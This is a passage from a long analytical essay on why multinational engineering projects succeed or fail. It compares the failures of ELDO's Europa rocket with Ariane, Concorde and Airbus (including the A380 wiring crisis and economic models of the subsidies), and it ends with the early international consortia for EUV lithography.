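| F9 | June 1970 | All | Fairing stayed on and third stage lost thrust, so the satellite fell into the Caribbean | A plug that came loose, and a valve in the third stage |
| F11 | November 1971 | All | Guidance computer stopped and the rocket broke up after about 150 seconds | Connections between units from different companies |

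ELDO never flew an F10. F11 was the only flight of Europa II, an improved version with its own inertial guidance, which works out the rocket's position from its movements.

The table shows that four of Europa's six flights with a live upper stage failed because of trouble inside one country's stage. F9 had both that kind of fault and an integration fault, and only F11 was plainly a failure of integration. This does not fit the usual account, which blames integration. The space consultant Stefan Barensky writes in *The Europa syndrome* (2006) that each element performed correctly by itself and that they failed only in combination. An MIT OpenCourseWare review of Johnson's book reports that all but one of the integrated launcher's failures began in communication problems between the countries.

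The two kinds of fault are hard to separate, however. After the failures of 1967, French investigators wanted to replace the second stage's power units, autopilot and sequencing equipment. Sequencers open valves and fire the charges that separate one stage from the next, so Johnson treats their timing as an interface, or boundary between components. Johnson also describes vibration as one of the first problems that rocket engineers had to address across the whole vehicle, because an engine can shake loose a connection that another group designed. An integrator might have caught some of the faults that the table assigns to one stage, but nobody can tell how many.

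### What ELDO could not change

ELDO had a chance to simplify the rocket in 1965. France had proposed abandoning most of the current work and going straight to a more powerful launcher. A working group rejected this but found that removing the French second stage would be a better way to save money. The two-stage launcher would have been slightly better than America's successful Thor-Delta and saved about $50 million. The French members refused because France would have had no important part in the first orbital flights. Europa kept its second stage, which caused the next two failures.

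The governments tried to strengthen the programme's central management in 1966. They appointed directors for each version of the rocket, planned an industrial group to integrate it, and agreed to give the Secretariat more control. But they also guaranteed each country work worth at least 80% of its contribution, which made it hard to take a task away from any of them. When ELDO cancelled an Italian motor in 1968 to save money, Italy demanded compensation and refused to vote for the next year's budget.

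ELDO did once overrule the builder of a stage. After the 1967 failures, the French wanted to redesign Coralie thoroughly, saying it needed "surgery not medicine". The other members feared a year's delay. The ELDO Council, made up of the member governments, decided to fly F7 with a slightly modified Coralie, and this time the stage worked. But governments had to meet to settle a question that a chief engineer should have been able to decide, and they could not do so for every technical detail.

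Costs rose steadily. In 1961 the members expected to spend £70 million, or $196 million, over five years. By the end of 1965 the estimate had reached $335 million, before a live second stage had flown. In July 1966 they set a ceiling of $626 million, although this also covered inertial guidance, motors to reach higher orbits, and a launch base at Kourou in French Guiana. Less than two years later, a working group estimated the total at $710 million to $770 million. ELDO had only $22 million left of a $107 million reserve for unforeseen costs.

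The members responded by cutting tests and equipment. Britain, which had considered leaving in 1966, refused to pay for any overrun. When Britain and Italy both blocked the 1969 budget, ELDO had to release its money one month at a time. The failures partly caused these quarrels, which then made the failures harder to fix.

### The inquiry

After F11 broke up, ELDO asked General Robert Aubinière to investigate both the accident and the management of the whole project. His commission reported in May 1972 and blamed the Secretariat's limited technical authority, which went back to the founding governments' insistence that national agencies place the contracts. The companies regarded the Secretariat's staff as bureaucrats. The Secretariat was also badly organised, with no central team in charge of the whole rocket, and some of the most basic technical documents did not exist.

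The commission found the worst example inside the German third stage. Two German companies, MBB and ERNO, had each made part of its electrical system. The wiring between the parts broke elementary rules, such as keeping wires that carry weak signals away from those that carry strong ones. Current in one wire can disturb the signal in another, so two correctly built units can disrupt each other once connected. Neither company took responsibility for the connection, nor did ASAT, the consortium they both worked for. Dividing Europa between countries therefore explains only part of the trouble, because the same problem arose within West Germany.

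The guidance computer was a prototype from the Jaguar fighter programme, which had since replaced it. Badenoch, in *Europe goes up with a bang*, adds that the British company Marconi supplied the guidance, control and telemetry units without explanatory information. The German team that installed them did not know how they worked. The commission thought that simple faults of this kind had probably stopped the computer, and it declared Europa II "unflightworthy" as it stood.

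Even so, the commission thought ELDO could save the rocket. It recommended making the Secretariat a central technical authority that could impose its decisions on contractors, and spending another 21 to 27 million accounting units (a unit was originally worth one dollar). It thought Europa II could then fly again in the summer of 1973, with normal prospects of success. This would have tested the effect of central authority much better than the comparison with Ariane does, because the authority would have changed while the hardware stayed nearly the same. But France and West Germany stopped the programme in April 1973, when the next rocket was already on its way to Guiana.

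Aubinière had a stake in the answer. He was about to become ELDO's Secretary General, so he was recommending more power for his own future office. He also still headed the French space agency, CNES, which had begun to design its own launcher. The wiring and the missing documents are therefore better evidence than his view of who should be in charge.

### The French take charge

ELDO had planned to follow Europa II with Europa III, a two-stage rocket with a large second stage burning liquid hydrogen, a technology Europe had yet to master. In September 1972 CNES proposed a cheaper rocket, later called Ariane, that would put about as much into high orbit as Europa III. It would keep the first stage planned for Europa III and base the second on the same materials and Viking engine. Only a small third stage would burn hydrogen, and work on its engine was well advanced. CNES put the cost at 1,700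 million francs, compared with about 2,600 million for Europa III, both before contingencies.

France wanted the rocket because it did not trust the United States to launch European communications satellites. NASA had agreed to launch the Franco-German satellite Symphonie as an experiment, but attached conditions to any commercial use. In December 1972 France offered to pay most of the new launcher's cost and bear the risks of developing it. In return, CNES would manage the project through a French-led prime contractor, which could choose foreign partners for their cost, speed and quality. France also asked that European programmes give its launcher priority over foreign ones.

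The governments reached a deal in the summer of 1973 by dividing up projects instead of the parts of a rocket. France wanted the launcher, West Germany wanted Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle, and Britain wanted a satellite for ships. Each agreed to help fund the others' projects. The deal allowed French engineers to shape the rocket's design.

France paid about two-thirds of Ariane's original development cost, according to Barensky, and the other countries delegated leadership to CNES. Under CNES, the French company Aérospatiale was the industrial architect, or integrator. Contributors still expected work in return for their money. Britain's offer of £4 million, for example, came with a contract for the inertial guidance, the kind of equipment that had failed on F11. But CNES had settled the main design before the partners divided the work, and the suppliers had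 to work within it.

The draft agreement of mid-1973 estimated the cost at 2,472 million francs, or 445 million accounting units, including a contingency. Barensky says Ariane flew on schedule and within budget. The first launch, on 24 December 1979, succeeded. The second failed in May 1980 because of unstable combustion in the first stage, and the fifth in September 1982 because of a faulty turbopump in the third. So Ariane also had bad components, but its builders found the faults and soon resumed launches. By 1984 it was launching satellites for the international operator Intelsat.

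### How much of the difference was authority

Luck is an unlikely explanation. Europa made six flights with a live upper stage and the first version of Ariane made eleven, for a total of 17 flights and nine successes. If success had nothing to do with which rocket was flying, the probability that all nine would belong to Ariane is

(number of ways to choose 9 of 11) / (number of ways to choose 9 of 17) = 55 / 24,310 ≈ 0.2%

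This overstates the certainty somewhat, because an uncorrected fault can cause several flights of the same rocket to fail. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by a few unlucky launches.

Simpler technology explains less of Ariane's success than it seems to. Ariane was simpler than Europa III, which was never built, but in one way it was more ambitious than the Europa II that flew, because it had a hydrogen stage. Europa's first stage, Blue Streak, was so old-fashioned that critics called it obsolete before the project began. Ariane did benefit from using the same engine in two stages, but ELDO would have found that very hard to arrange because Britain, France and West Germany each had a stage to build.

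Experience probably mattered more than having a strong chief engineer. West Germany had no rocket programme to build on in 1960, and its Astris stage was involved in every failure from F7 onwards. The British had already spent years on Blue Streak and had a reliable stage by the second flight. Most of Ariane's engineers started with a decade of European and French rocketry to draw on. They also inherited the Kourou base, and CNES's *Europa 2* confirms that Ariane's first stage drew on the design for Europa III. ELDO might well have lost several early rockets even with a strong chief engineer.

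An American example supports this. In the 1950s the US Air Force gave Ramo-Wooldridge technical direction of its Atlas missile but barred it from making any hardware. Ramo-Wooldridge redesigned the nose cone, which halved the cone's weight and allowed the missile to have three engines instead of five. ELDO's Secretariat could not have forced a change of that size on its members. Yet Atlas failed at an alarming rate in tests in 1956 and 1957, and Johnson attributes much of this to informal management. The air force then had to impose stricter control over designs and testing.

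France's commitment is the hardest factor to separate from authority, since CNES got control largely because France paid. A lead state that covers most of the bill can also keep a programme going after a failure, as France did in 1980. Britain, ELDO's largest contributor, had lost interest by 1966, and giving the Secretariat full design authority would not have stopped it from refusing to pay.

The best evidence that central authority can work without a dominant country is the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), ELDO's sister organisation, which built scientific satellites. Its members included most of ELDO's and had at least as many national interests to protect. ESRO put three satellites into orbit on American rockets in 1968, while ELDO was struggling with its second and third stages. NASA (2013), summarising Johnson, credits management practices that ESRO borrowed from NASA.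 ELDO adopted a few of the same practices, but according to Johnson it lacked the authority to apply them consistently. The comparison is limited because a small satellite is easier to build than a rocket, and ESRO also had serious cost overruns.

Inexperience probably caused most of Europa's early faults. The lack of a design authority may explain only a minority of the individual failures, but it explains much of why the rocket didn't improve. By 1971 ELDO had made ten flights, including five failures with live upper stages. An organisation that was learning from those failures should not have launched an eleventh rocket with badly arranged wiring and a computer its installers did not understand.

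### Ariane's later troubles

Europe's governments asked for larger shares of the work when they approved a new rocket, Ariane 5, in 1987. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence and exploded, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the builders had reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4 without testing it for the new rocket's flight conditions. Like Kasper's gap mechanism, the unit was a familiar component in a machine with different requirements. It had worked on Ariane 4, but its software contained errors that mattered on Ariane 5.

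The failure also destroyed four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million. Furniss reported that Roger Bonnet, a senior official at the European Space Agency (ESA), blamed programme management. Ariane's organisation had made integration much more reliable, but experienced integrators can still miss an interaction between parts, especially when they trust a part because it has worked before.

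In December 2002 the first flight of a more powerful version of Ariane 5 also failed. Universe Today's *Ariane Inquiry Board Submits its Findings* reports that the inquiry found a leak in a cooling system. Barensky blames the leak on layers of delegated responsibility. A Swedish company had made the engine nozzle for a German company, which worked for a French one. The French company took orders from the launch operator Arianespace but specifications from two space agencies and an industrial architect. This plausibly explains why nobody caught the weakness, but it is one journalist's reading, and a single manufacturer could also have designed a nozzle that leaked.

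As a remedy, ESA's members in 2003 made one company, the aerospace group EADS, responsible for producing the whole rocket, but kept most of the national work shares. They evidently thought one company could integrate the rocket even with work allotted by country, as long as the suppliers answered to it. The shares still cost money. Governments agreed to support Ariane with €160 million a year until 2009, and Barensky complained that France, Germany and Italy were maintaining overlapping skills in rocket engines.

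ArianeGroup, a joint company of Airbus and Safran, was the single industrial leader of Ariane 6 from early on. The rocket was due to fly in 2020 and first flew in July 2024. The pandemic and ordinary technical problems contributed to the delay, so it is weak evidence about the effect of work shares alone. It does show that having an integrator doesn't guarantee speed. But Ariane 6 reached orbit on its first flight, while Europa never reached orbit in eleven flights.

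## Concorde and Airbus

Britain and France signed a treaty to develop a supersonic airliner in 1962, the same year they agreed to build Europa. They expected Concorde to cost £70 million. By the time it entered service in 1976, the programme had cost between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion, more than twenty times as much, although inflation accounts for part of the increase. The partners built 20 aircraft, six of them for development, and the other 14 went to British Airways and Air France. Airlines had taken options on 116, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Contender*.

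Britain and France integrated a very difficult machine in Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, but they had almost nobody to sell it to. The partnership was wasteful because two governments and two companies shared the management and each country had a final assembly line doing the same work. This waste does not explain the lack of customers, however. The economist Paul Seabright writes in *National and European Champions* that engineers drove the project more than customers did and that the cabin was uncomfortable. Concorde also met regulatory obstacles in the United States.

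Airbus began while Concorde was still in development and involved some of the same people. Its founders had seen what went wrong.

### Dropping the British engine

In 1967 the French company Sud-Aviation, which was building Concorde with the British, asked the engineer Roger Béteille to lead the design of a large airliner with British and German partners. The first design had about 300 seats and two Rolls-Royce RB.207 engines, which had not yet been built. Most of Britain's money was to go to Rolls-Royce for the engine.

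On visits to Rolls-Royce, Béteille noticed that the people he used to discuss the RB.207 with were gone. They had moved to a smaller engine that the company hoped to sell to Lockheed. He concluded that the Airbus would never get its engine, but he did not tell the partners because he thought they would cancel the project. Instead he gave ten engineers a specification for a twin-engine jet that Frank Kolk, chief engineer of American Airlines, had written in 1966, and told them to use existing engines. They designed a 250-seat aircraft. Béteille kept the name A300, which no longer matched the number of seats, to avoid drawing attention to the change.

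The partners announced the smaller aircraft at the end of 1968, and the British government left the project. France and West Germany split the costs, and the A300 flew with American engines from General Electric. The British company Hawker Siddeley stayed as a subcontractor and made the wings.

Béteille had dropped the part of the aircraft that one founding government cared about most, and the project survived. ELDO's staff never managed anything similar, even when a working group found that Europa would be cheaper without its French stage. But Béteille acted secretly, and it worked only because two other governments were willing to pay Britain's share. This account relies largely on what he recalled many years later.

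### One headquarters

The partners founded Airbus Industrie in 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French form of partnership that wine cooperatives typically used. Airbus bought sections of aircraft from its owners and sold the finished aircraft. According to American Compass (2023), a think tank that favours industrial policy, France supplied the A300's cockpit, control systems and parts of the fuselage, Germany made other fuselage sections, Britain the wings, the Netherlands the flaps and spoilers, and Spain the horizontal tailplane.

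Like Europa, the A300 was made in pieces in several countries. But the Airbus partners, represented by a supervisory board, left all day-to-day decisions to a small headquarters in Toulouse. The headquarters did the basic design, final assembly and flight testing, sold the aircraft, and supported the airlines that flew them.

Felix Kracht, the production director, had worked on a Franco-German military transport. He and Béteille insisted on a single assembly line, but they did not want to move hundreds of workers from Hamburg and Manchester to Toulouse. Their solution was "light assembly", in which each factory delivered its section with the wiring, pipes, air ducts and insulation already installed, so Toulouse needed few people to join the sections.

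Light assembly depended on matching interfaces between the parts. A British wing with its pipes already installed fits a fuselage only if every pipe ends where the fuselage builder expects, so somebody had to set those positions before either factory started work. Headquarters could do this because it did the basic design. Mistakes would show up in Toulouse, where the people who had to deliver the aircraft would see them.

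Many of those people stayed for a long time. Béteille remained until 1985. Adam Brown, who joined from Hawker Siddeley in 1973, was still there 30 years later, as head of strategic planning. Their knowledge of how to fit an airliner together therefore stayed at headquarters, whereas the researchers in Japan's VLSI laboratory went back to their employers after four years.

### Finding airlines to buy it

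The A300 entered service on schedule in 1974, just as fuel prices soared and airlines stopped ordering. Airbus delivered only 57 in the first five years and 155 in the next four, according to yearly figures in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988).

Airbus sold no aircraft for 16 months, until April 1977, and finished aircraft without buyers stood on the tarmac in Toulouse. In 1976 Bernard Lathière, a senior French official, became its president with instructions to save Airbus or close it. Western Airlines, which had ordered eight A300s, bought Boeing 727s instead in January 1977. Airbus then cancelled orders for parts for aircraft due in 1979.

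The American carrier Eastern Airlines rescued the A300 programme. Eastern was losing money and needed more efficient aircraft, but it did not want to risk buying from an unfamiliar supplier. Airbus lent it four A300s free for six months, and in April 1978 Eastern bought 23. Sematech later tried something similar with GCA's steppers, but GCA never got orders on that scale.

Airbus could not count on the airlines of its own member countries. Britain rejoined the programme in the late 1970s, with the nationalised British Aerospace as a full partner, but British Airways bought Boeing's new 757 as part of the same political bargain. Airbus therefore had to make aircraft that appealed to airlines, which, unlike Soviet computer users, could buy elsewhere. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* calls this focus on the customer the biggest factor in Airbus's success. It probably helped that airlines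 are easy customers to understand. Seabright observes that they mostly want to carry a given number of people a given distance, safely and with as little fuel as possible.

Béteille calculated that Airbus needed 30% of the market to cover its costs, so it had to offer a family of aircraft. The A310, a smaller version of the A300, came next. For the A320, which competed with Boeing's 737, he chose fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the moving surfaces of the wings and tail. Later Airbus aircraft used the same system, so airlines could save money by training pilots to fly the whole family. Northwest Airlines ordered 100 A320s in 1986.

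Governments paid for much of this through launch aid, which was lent on better terms than a bank would offer. Airbus repaid the loans through a levy on each aircraft it sold, so the governments shared the loss if an aircraft sold badly. American Compass puts total launch aid at more than $22 billion by 2018, some of which Airbus repaid. Brown says Britain more than recovered the money it lent British Aerospace for the A320, though as an Airbus executive he had an interest in defending the loans.

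Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, after 20 years, and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. By contrast, General Signal closed GCA's stepper business after owning it for five years. Few private owners would have supported Airbus through the 1970s, so long-term public funding was probably necessary. It was not sufficient, since Concorde had plenty of it too.

### The A380's wiring

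By the late 1990s Airbus wanted to build the world's largest airliner, the A380. The partnership had become awkward for such a large investment because each partner kept its costs in its own accounts. The governments and companies insisted on forming a single company first. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), which owned 80% of Airbus. Britain's BAE Systems kept the other 20%. EADS had two chief executives, one French and one German.

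The A380 was still built from parts made in different countries, but it was far more complicated than the A300. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) reports that it had 98,000 wires and 40,000 connectors. To fit them in, the engineers relied on a digital mock-up, a shared computer model that let them check that a part had enough room before anyone made it.

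Noël Forgeard, then chief executive of Airbus, asked its engineers in every country to use the same design software, Catia 5. The Germans continued with the older Catia 4. According to Shelley's *What can go wrong when you give IT the large*, the Spanish did too, while the French and British used the new version. Tom Williams, the executive who later took charge of production, said that the Germans entered their work into the mock-up in ways that distorted the results. Several newspapers describe the German drawings as two-dimensional. This was probably because of how the engineers worked, since Catia 4 could also model parts in three dimensions.

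Hamburg built large sections of the fuselage and installed their harnesses, or bundles of wires. When workers tried to join these sections to the French ones, some wires did not reach their connectors, and some bundles were too thick to bend as the mock-up showed. Williams told AIN (*Airbus gets to grips with wire woes*, 2006) that brackets did not fit and that there were walls where the model showed open space.

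Part of the problem was that Airbus had used a lot of aluminium wire, which is lighter than copper but bulkier, and a bend shortens it more. The models did not allow for this properly, so a cable running the length of the aircraft could end up half a metre short, an error of less than 1% in an aircraft about 73 metres long. Every bend shortened the wire, so the errors accumulated like the temperature errors that all push a scanner's overlay in one direction.

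Meanwhile the design kept changing, as each airline wanted its own cabin and test flights led to further modifications. Andreas Fehring, a German cabin engineer who led part of the recovery, told Kingsley-Jones of Flight International that Airbus had customised the aircraft and increased production at the same time. Every change had to go through the faulty mock-up. Sections began to reach Toulouse with their wiring unfinished, which defeated the purpose of light assembly. Workers there had to string wires by hand behind air ducts already in place and record every change.

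Airbus noticed the trouble with the A380 in the spring of 2005 but underestimated it. China Daily's *EADS says A380 jet to be delayed a year* (2006) reports how far Airbus cut its delivery targets in June 2006, and domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006) gives the new schedule announced that October.

| Year | Deliveries planned before June 2006 | Plan of June 2006 | Plan of October 2006 |
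| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| 2008 | 35 | 28 | 13 |
| 2009 | 45 | 40 | 25 |
| Total | 105 | 77 | 39 |

The October plan put the programme two years behind schedule. The Birmingham Post's *More delays increased costs feared* puts the cost of the delay at €4.8 billion in lost operating profit. EADS had expected to recover its investment after selling 250 aircraft, but Aviation Strategy's *Airbus* (2006) reports that the company raised this figure to 420.

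Christian Streiff, who became chief executive of Airbus that summer, considered stopping production. The head of sales, John Leahy, warned that the line might take two years to restart and that many customers would leave. So workers wired roughly the first two dozen aircraft largely by hand while engineers redesigned the harnesses for the rest. By December more than 1,000 engineers from Hamburg were working in Toulouse. Singapore Airlines flew the first passengers in October 2007.

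### A merger without a single chain of command

Incompatible software, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for the failure. Even if every site had used Catia 5, engineers could still have given it the wrong rule for bending aluminium, and the airlines would still have wanted different cabins. Aviation Strategy also blames the choice of Hamburg, which had not assembled such large fuselage sections before. Hamburg got the work partly because governments expected jobs in return for launch aid. Combining a new factory, an inexperienced workforce and a new product is risky in any company.

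Even so, Forgeard lacked the authority to impose common software. He asked for a common tool at the start of the programme, but one of the main sites went on without it for years. Streiff concluded that the company had never fully integrated its national parts, according to AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet*. The old partnership had given Toulouse clear control over a limited set of decisions, including how the sections fitted together. The merged company controlled everything on paper, but its managers still had to consider how France and Germany would react. Williams said of the repairs that a solution had "to work at a political level, as well".

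National loyalties may also have delayed reports of the problem. A French union leader accused the Germans of hiding it to protect their own jobs, but had an interest in blaming them because both countries expected cuts. Aviation Strategy reports that engineers in Toulouse were slow to help because they blamed Germany for the fault. Streiff resigned in October 2006, after about three months, because the owners would not give one person full control even in a crisis of this size, and EADS would not let him carry out his plans without going through its board.

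In *Learning from a Drastic Failure*, Dörfler and Baumann (2014) separate Airbus's task of solving the problems that caused the failure from that of changing the organisation accordingly. Airbus started on the problems by replacing managers in Hamburg, slowing production and improving the mock-up. Under a restructuring plan called Power8, it then moved towards one design platform for all 16 sites, and in 2007 EADS replaced its paired chief executives with a single one.

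The division of work changed much less. Hamburg still built fuselage sections and shipped them to Toulouse, then got the aircraft back to fit the cabin and paint it. The president of Emirates, the A380's largest customer, thought a better arrangement could cut the cost of building aircraft by 20 to 30%.

In 2006 Aviation Strategy argued that spreading production across countries was not itself the mistake with the A380, since Boeing was doing the same with its 787. But the 787 then reached its first airline more than three years late. Boeing had no governments dividing up its factories, so politics cannot fully explain Airbus's problems with the A380. Splitting a new airliner among many builders is difficult for any integrator.

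### Whether the subsidies paid

Economists have tried to work out whether Europe got its money's worth. Baldwin and Krugman built a model of competition between the A300 and Boeing's 767, treating them as perfect substitutes. Aircraft get cheaper to make with experience, which they represent as

c = h × K^(−0.2)

where c is the cost of making the next aircraft, K is the number already built and h is a constant for each company. Each doubling of K cuts the cost by about 13%. The value of the whole programme is

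V = −F + Σ (pₜ − cₜ) xₜ Rᵗ

where F is the initial investment of $1.5 billion, p is the price, x is the number sold in year t, and R reduces the value of money that arrives later. Each company chooses how many aircraft to build, taking its rival's plans as given. To match the prices and market shares of 1984, Baldwin and Krugman had to assume that Airbus's production costs were 17% higher than Boeing's for the same amount of experience.

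They then removed Airbus from the model, and Boeing, without a competitor, charged about 40% more. European airlines and passengers had therefore gained from the subsidy. Whether they gained more than taxpayers spent depends on the discount rate, the return governments could have earned elsewhere. The amounts here are in millions of 1974 dollars.

| Discount rate | Gain to European customers | Cost of the subsidy | Net result for Europe |
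| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 1,881 | 1,294 | +587 |
| 5% | 1,434 | 1,471 | −37 |
| 10% | 790 | 1,672 | −882 |

At 5%, the United States lost about $3 billion, because Boeing's lost profits far exceeded the savings to American customers. Baldwin and Krugman conclude that the A300 was bad for both Europe and the United States. This is harsher than their figures justify, since Europe almost breaks even at 5%. The result also depends on how strongly airlines respond to price, which Baldwin and Krugman had to guess. For the table, they assumed that a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 2%. If it cuts sales by 1.57%, the subsidy costs only $301 million and European customers gain nearly $2 billion. If it cuts sales by 2.5%, the subsidy costs about $2 billion and European customers gain about $1 billion.

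Two economists commented on the model when it appeared. Richard Harris objected that the subsidy was inferred rather than measured, and that the model left out the help Boeing got from military contracts. Catherine Mann noted that McDonnell Douglas might have built a rival to the 767 if Airbus had not, and that a manufacturer uses what it learns on one aircraft to build the next. Mann's second point matters most for judging whether a state can create an integrator, because a calculation that covers only the A300 includes most of the cost of setting up Airbus but leaves out the A320, which the same organisation built later.

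Seabright and Damien Neven reached a more favourable result in a simulation published in 1995. As Seabright summarised it ten years later, they expected governments to earn a comfortable return on their investment in Airbus, mainly at the expense of Boeing's profits, with only modest gains for airlines and passengers. Airbus weakened McDonnell Douglas, which might otherwise have kept prices down, and dividing the market left each manufacturer with smaller production runs. Baldwin and Krugman had found nearly the opposite, that customers gained but the investment lost money.

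Irwin and Pavcnik (2001) used actual prices and sales in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*. In 1992 Europe and the United States agreed to limit direct government support to a third of an aircraft's development cost and to ban production subsidies. Allowing for economic growth, oil prices, market concentration and the general trend, they found that prices rose by about 3.7% after the agreement for both Boeing and Airbus. This suggests that airlines had been receiving part of the subsidy through lower aircraft prices, which supports Baldwin and Krugman on that point. The evidence is limited because the agreement covered every manufacturer at once, so something else that happened around 1992 could have raised prices.

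They also estimated how airlines choose between large aircraft, using data from 1969 to 1998, and used the results to forecast the effect of the A380. They expected it to take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range market from Boeing's 747, but more from Airbus's own large aircraft.

Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after delivering 251, almost exactly the number it had originally needed to break even but far fewer than the 420 it needed after the wiring failure. Aviation Week's *Analyzing The Airbus A380's Premature End* puts the development costs at about €25 billion, which Airbus will never recover, and blames managers for misreading the market. The wiring failure made a doubtful investment much worse, but better wiring would not have changed airlines' growing preference for smaller aircraft. In this respect, the A380 was closer to Concorde than to the A300, although by then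 Airbus had other aircraft to sell.

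## Three consortia for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and one working machine

Chipmakers hoped to use EUV lithography by about 2005, but nobody could supply a machine fit for a factory until the late 2010s. The A380 had the opposite problem, because Airbus could build more of them than airlines wanted. Consortia in the United States, Europe and Japan all tried to develop EUV machines, and by 2009 each region had built a complete one that could print chip patterns. American government laboratories built the first. Only ASML turned its prototype into a product, which took from 2006 to 2019.

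### The American prototype

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented early images made with extreme ultraviolet light in 1986. His audience seemed not to believe him, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). AT&T's Bell Labs and the US Energy Department's laboratories soon took up similar work, and the department funded a national programme from 1994. When budget cuts ended the programme, Intel paid to keep the researchers together.

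In 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD formed EUV LLC, a company that agreed to pay three of the laboratories $250 million over three years. *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (Semiconductor Digest, 1997) reports that this covered all of their costs. Micron, IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon joined later. The government contributed the laboratories' staff and the years of research they had already done. DARPA also estimated that it had spent $1 billion on various kinds of advanced lithography by 2005.

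Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background* describes how the laboratories divided the work. Sandia developed the light source and integrated the system, Lawrence Livermore made the mirror coatings and looked for defects, and Lawrence Berkeley measured the optics. Sandia also designed and assembled the prototype, the Engineering Test Stand, which the partners announced in April 2001. EUV LLC's programme manager, Chuck Gwyn, said the machine proved that EUV lithography worked, and Intel expected processors made with the technology in 2005 or 2006. Sandia Lab News reported that Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, hoped to have a machine on the production floor "in a couple of years".

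The Test Stand is good evidence that government staff can integrate a very complex machine, at least once, but it was far from a product. Its projection optics had four mirrors, while SVG planned six for its commercial version (Derbyshire 1999, *SVG builds 157-nm bridge to EUV*). At 70% per reflection, the two extra mirrors would pass only about half of the light, so a factory machine would need a source twice as powerful to deliver the same amount of light to the wafer. Many of the researchers rotated through the project and then took their experience to other work at the laboratories, which was useful for the laboratories but left no permanent team to develop the next machine.

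EUV LLC's members made chips, so they needed an equipment maker to take over the design. Nikon was the obvious candidate, which had half of the world lithography market, while American companies had less than 10%. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, report that EUV LLC was negotiating a licence with Nikon, and that critics feared this would give American technology to a competitor strong enough to destroy the American lithography industry. Supporters replied that the chipmakers were paying for the work and should be free to choose the best manufacturer.

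The US government prevented EUV LLC from licensing Japanese suppliers. SVG signed a development agreement in January 1998. ASML joined in 1999 at Intel's urging, despite objections from some officials. In return, ASML promised to build a factory in the United States comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and to share what it learned in Europe. ASML bought SVG in 2001, combining two companies that might have competed to develop the American prototype.

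EUV LLC closed in 2004 with many problems unsolved, including weak light sources and mask defects. The defence company Northrop Grumman had taken over TRW, one of the companies developing light sources for the consortium. Northrop Grumman left the field and gave its EUV patents to the University of Central Florida.

### ASML takes charge in Europe

The European programme EUCLIDES ran from 1998 to 2000. The European Commission partly funded it with $8.68 million, according to Photonics Online's *European Group to Focus on UV Lithography*. That was about 3.5% of what EUV LLC had promised the American laboratories. But EUCLIDES had an equipment maker in charge from the beginning. *EUCLIDES* (Kaiser and Ockwell, 1999) names ASML as the system integrator, with Zeiss making the mirrors and the British company Oxford Instruments studying a light source. Dutch and German public institutes worked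 as subcontractors.

ASML and its subcontractors therefore studied the components as parts of a factory machine. For example, the resist on a wafer gives off vapour in a vacuum, which can contaminate the mirrors. A thin window between the wafer and the optics would stop the vapour but also absorb some of the light. Engineers at the Dutch institute TNO proposed blowing a little gas towards the wafer instead. Their calculations suggested that this would cut the contamination by a factor of more than a million, although the first, unoptimised test reduced it only by a factor of 100.

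Oxford Instruments, one of the three founding partners, wanted to supply a synchrotron, a ring in which magnets bend a beam of electrons so that it gives off light. A synchrotron produced no debris, and the company expected it to cost less to run than a plasma source. But ASML's later machines all used plasma, and Oxford Instruments was not a partner in the next programme. The Europeans were able to go ahead without a founding partner's preferred component. This was easier than it would have been for ELDO to drop the French stage of its rocket, because EUCLIDES had deliberately compared both kinds of source.

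The next programme, EXTATIC, began in June 2001 under MEDEA+, a European scheme for joint industrial research in microelectronics. Its partners were ASML, Zeiss and two French companies, SAGEM and Xenocs. MEDEA+'s *Extreme ultraviolet alpha tool integration consortium (EXTATIC)* lists system architecture, system engineering and programme management as one work package, with ASML as coordinator. Zeiss designed the optics and integrated them into a complete unit, which it sent to ASML. Other MEDEA+ projects developed masks, light sources and resists to the same schedule.

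Public money paid for a minority of this work. The Dutch government gave ASML €54.5 million each for EXTATIC and another lithography project, FLUOR, which covered about 23% of the projects' combined cost of €464.7 million, according to Agence Europe's *State aid for FLUOR and EXTATIC authorised* (2001). Germany added €60 million for its own companies' part in the European EUV work, as CORDIS's *German grant for Eureka project approved* reports. In May 2026 the European Commission approved €222 million from Germany to help Zeiss develop and industrialise the next generation of EUV optics, according to Evertiq's *Commission approves 288m German state aid for chip value chain* (2026).

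### EUVA and the Japanese machines

Japan began with a research programme at ASET, an existing consortium, in 1998. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, says that ASET's early projects were meant to improve chipmaking equipment, but equipment makers had no direct part in running the research. The results were technically good but attracted little interest. So when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, the successor to MITI) set up the EUV association EUVA in June 2002, it included Nikon and Canon as full members. The other full members were the light-source makers Komatsu, Ushio and Gigaphoton and the chipmakers Toshiba, NEC, Fujitsu and, after a merger, Renesas.

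METI paid for the research through contracts from its agency NEDO. Unlike the VLSI project, EUVA had no large joint laboratory, and the work took place inside Nikon, Canon, Komatsu and Ushio. Nikon built a machine called EUV1 that could print a full-sized field, while Canon built one for small fields. Komatsu and Ushio developed different kinds of light source and competed to meet the same target. Developing two sources was sensible, since nobody knew which would work. But EUVA had no single machine whose design anyone could control, and the two companies that could have integrated one, Nikon and Canon, were competitors.

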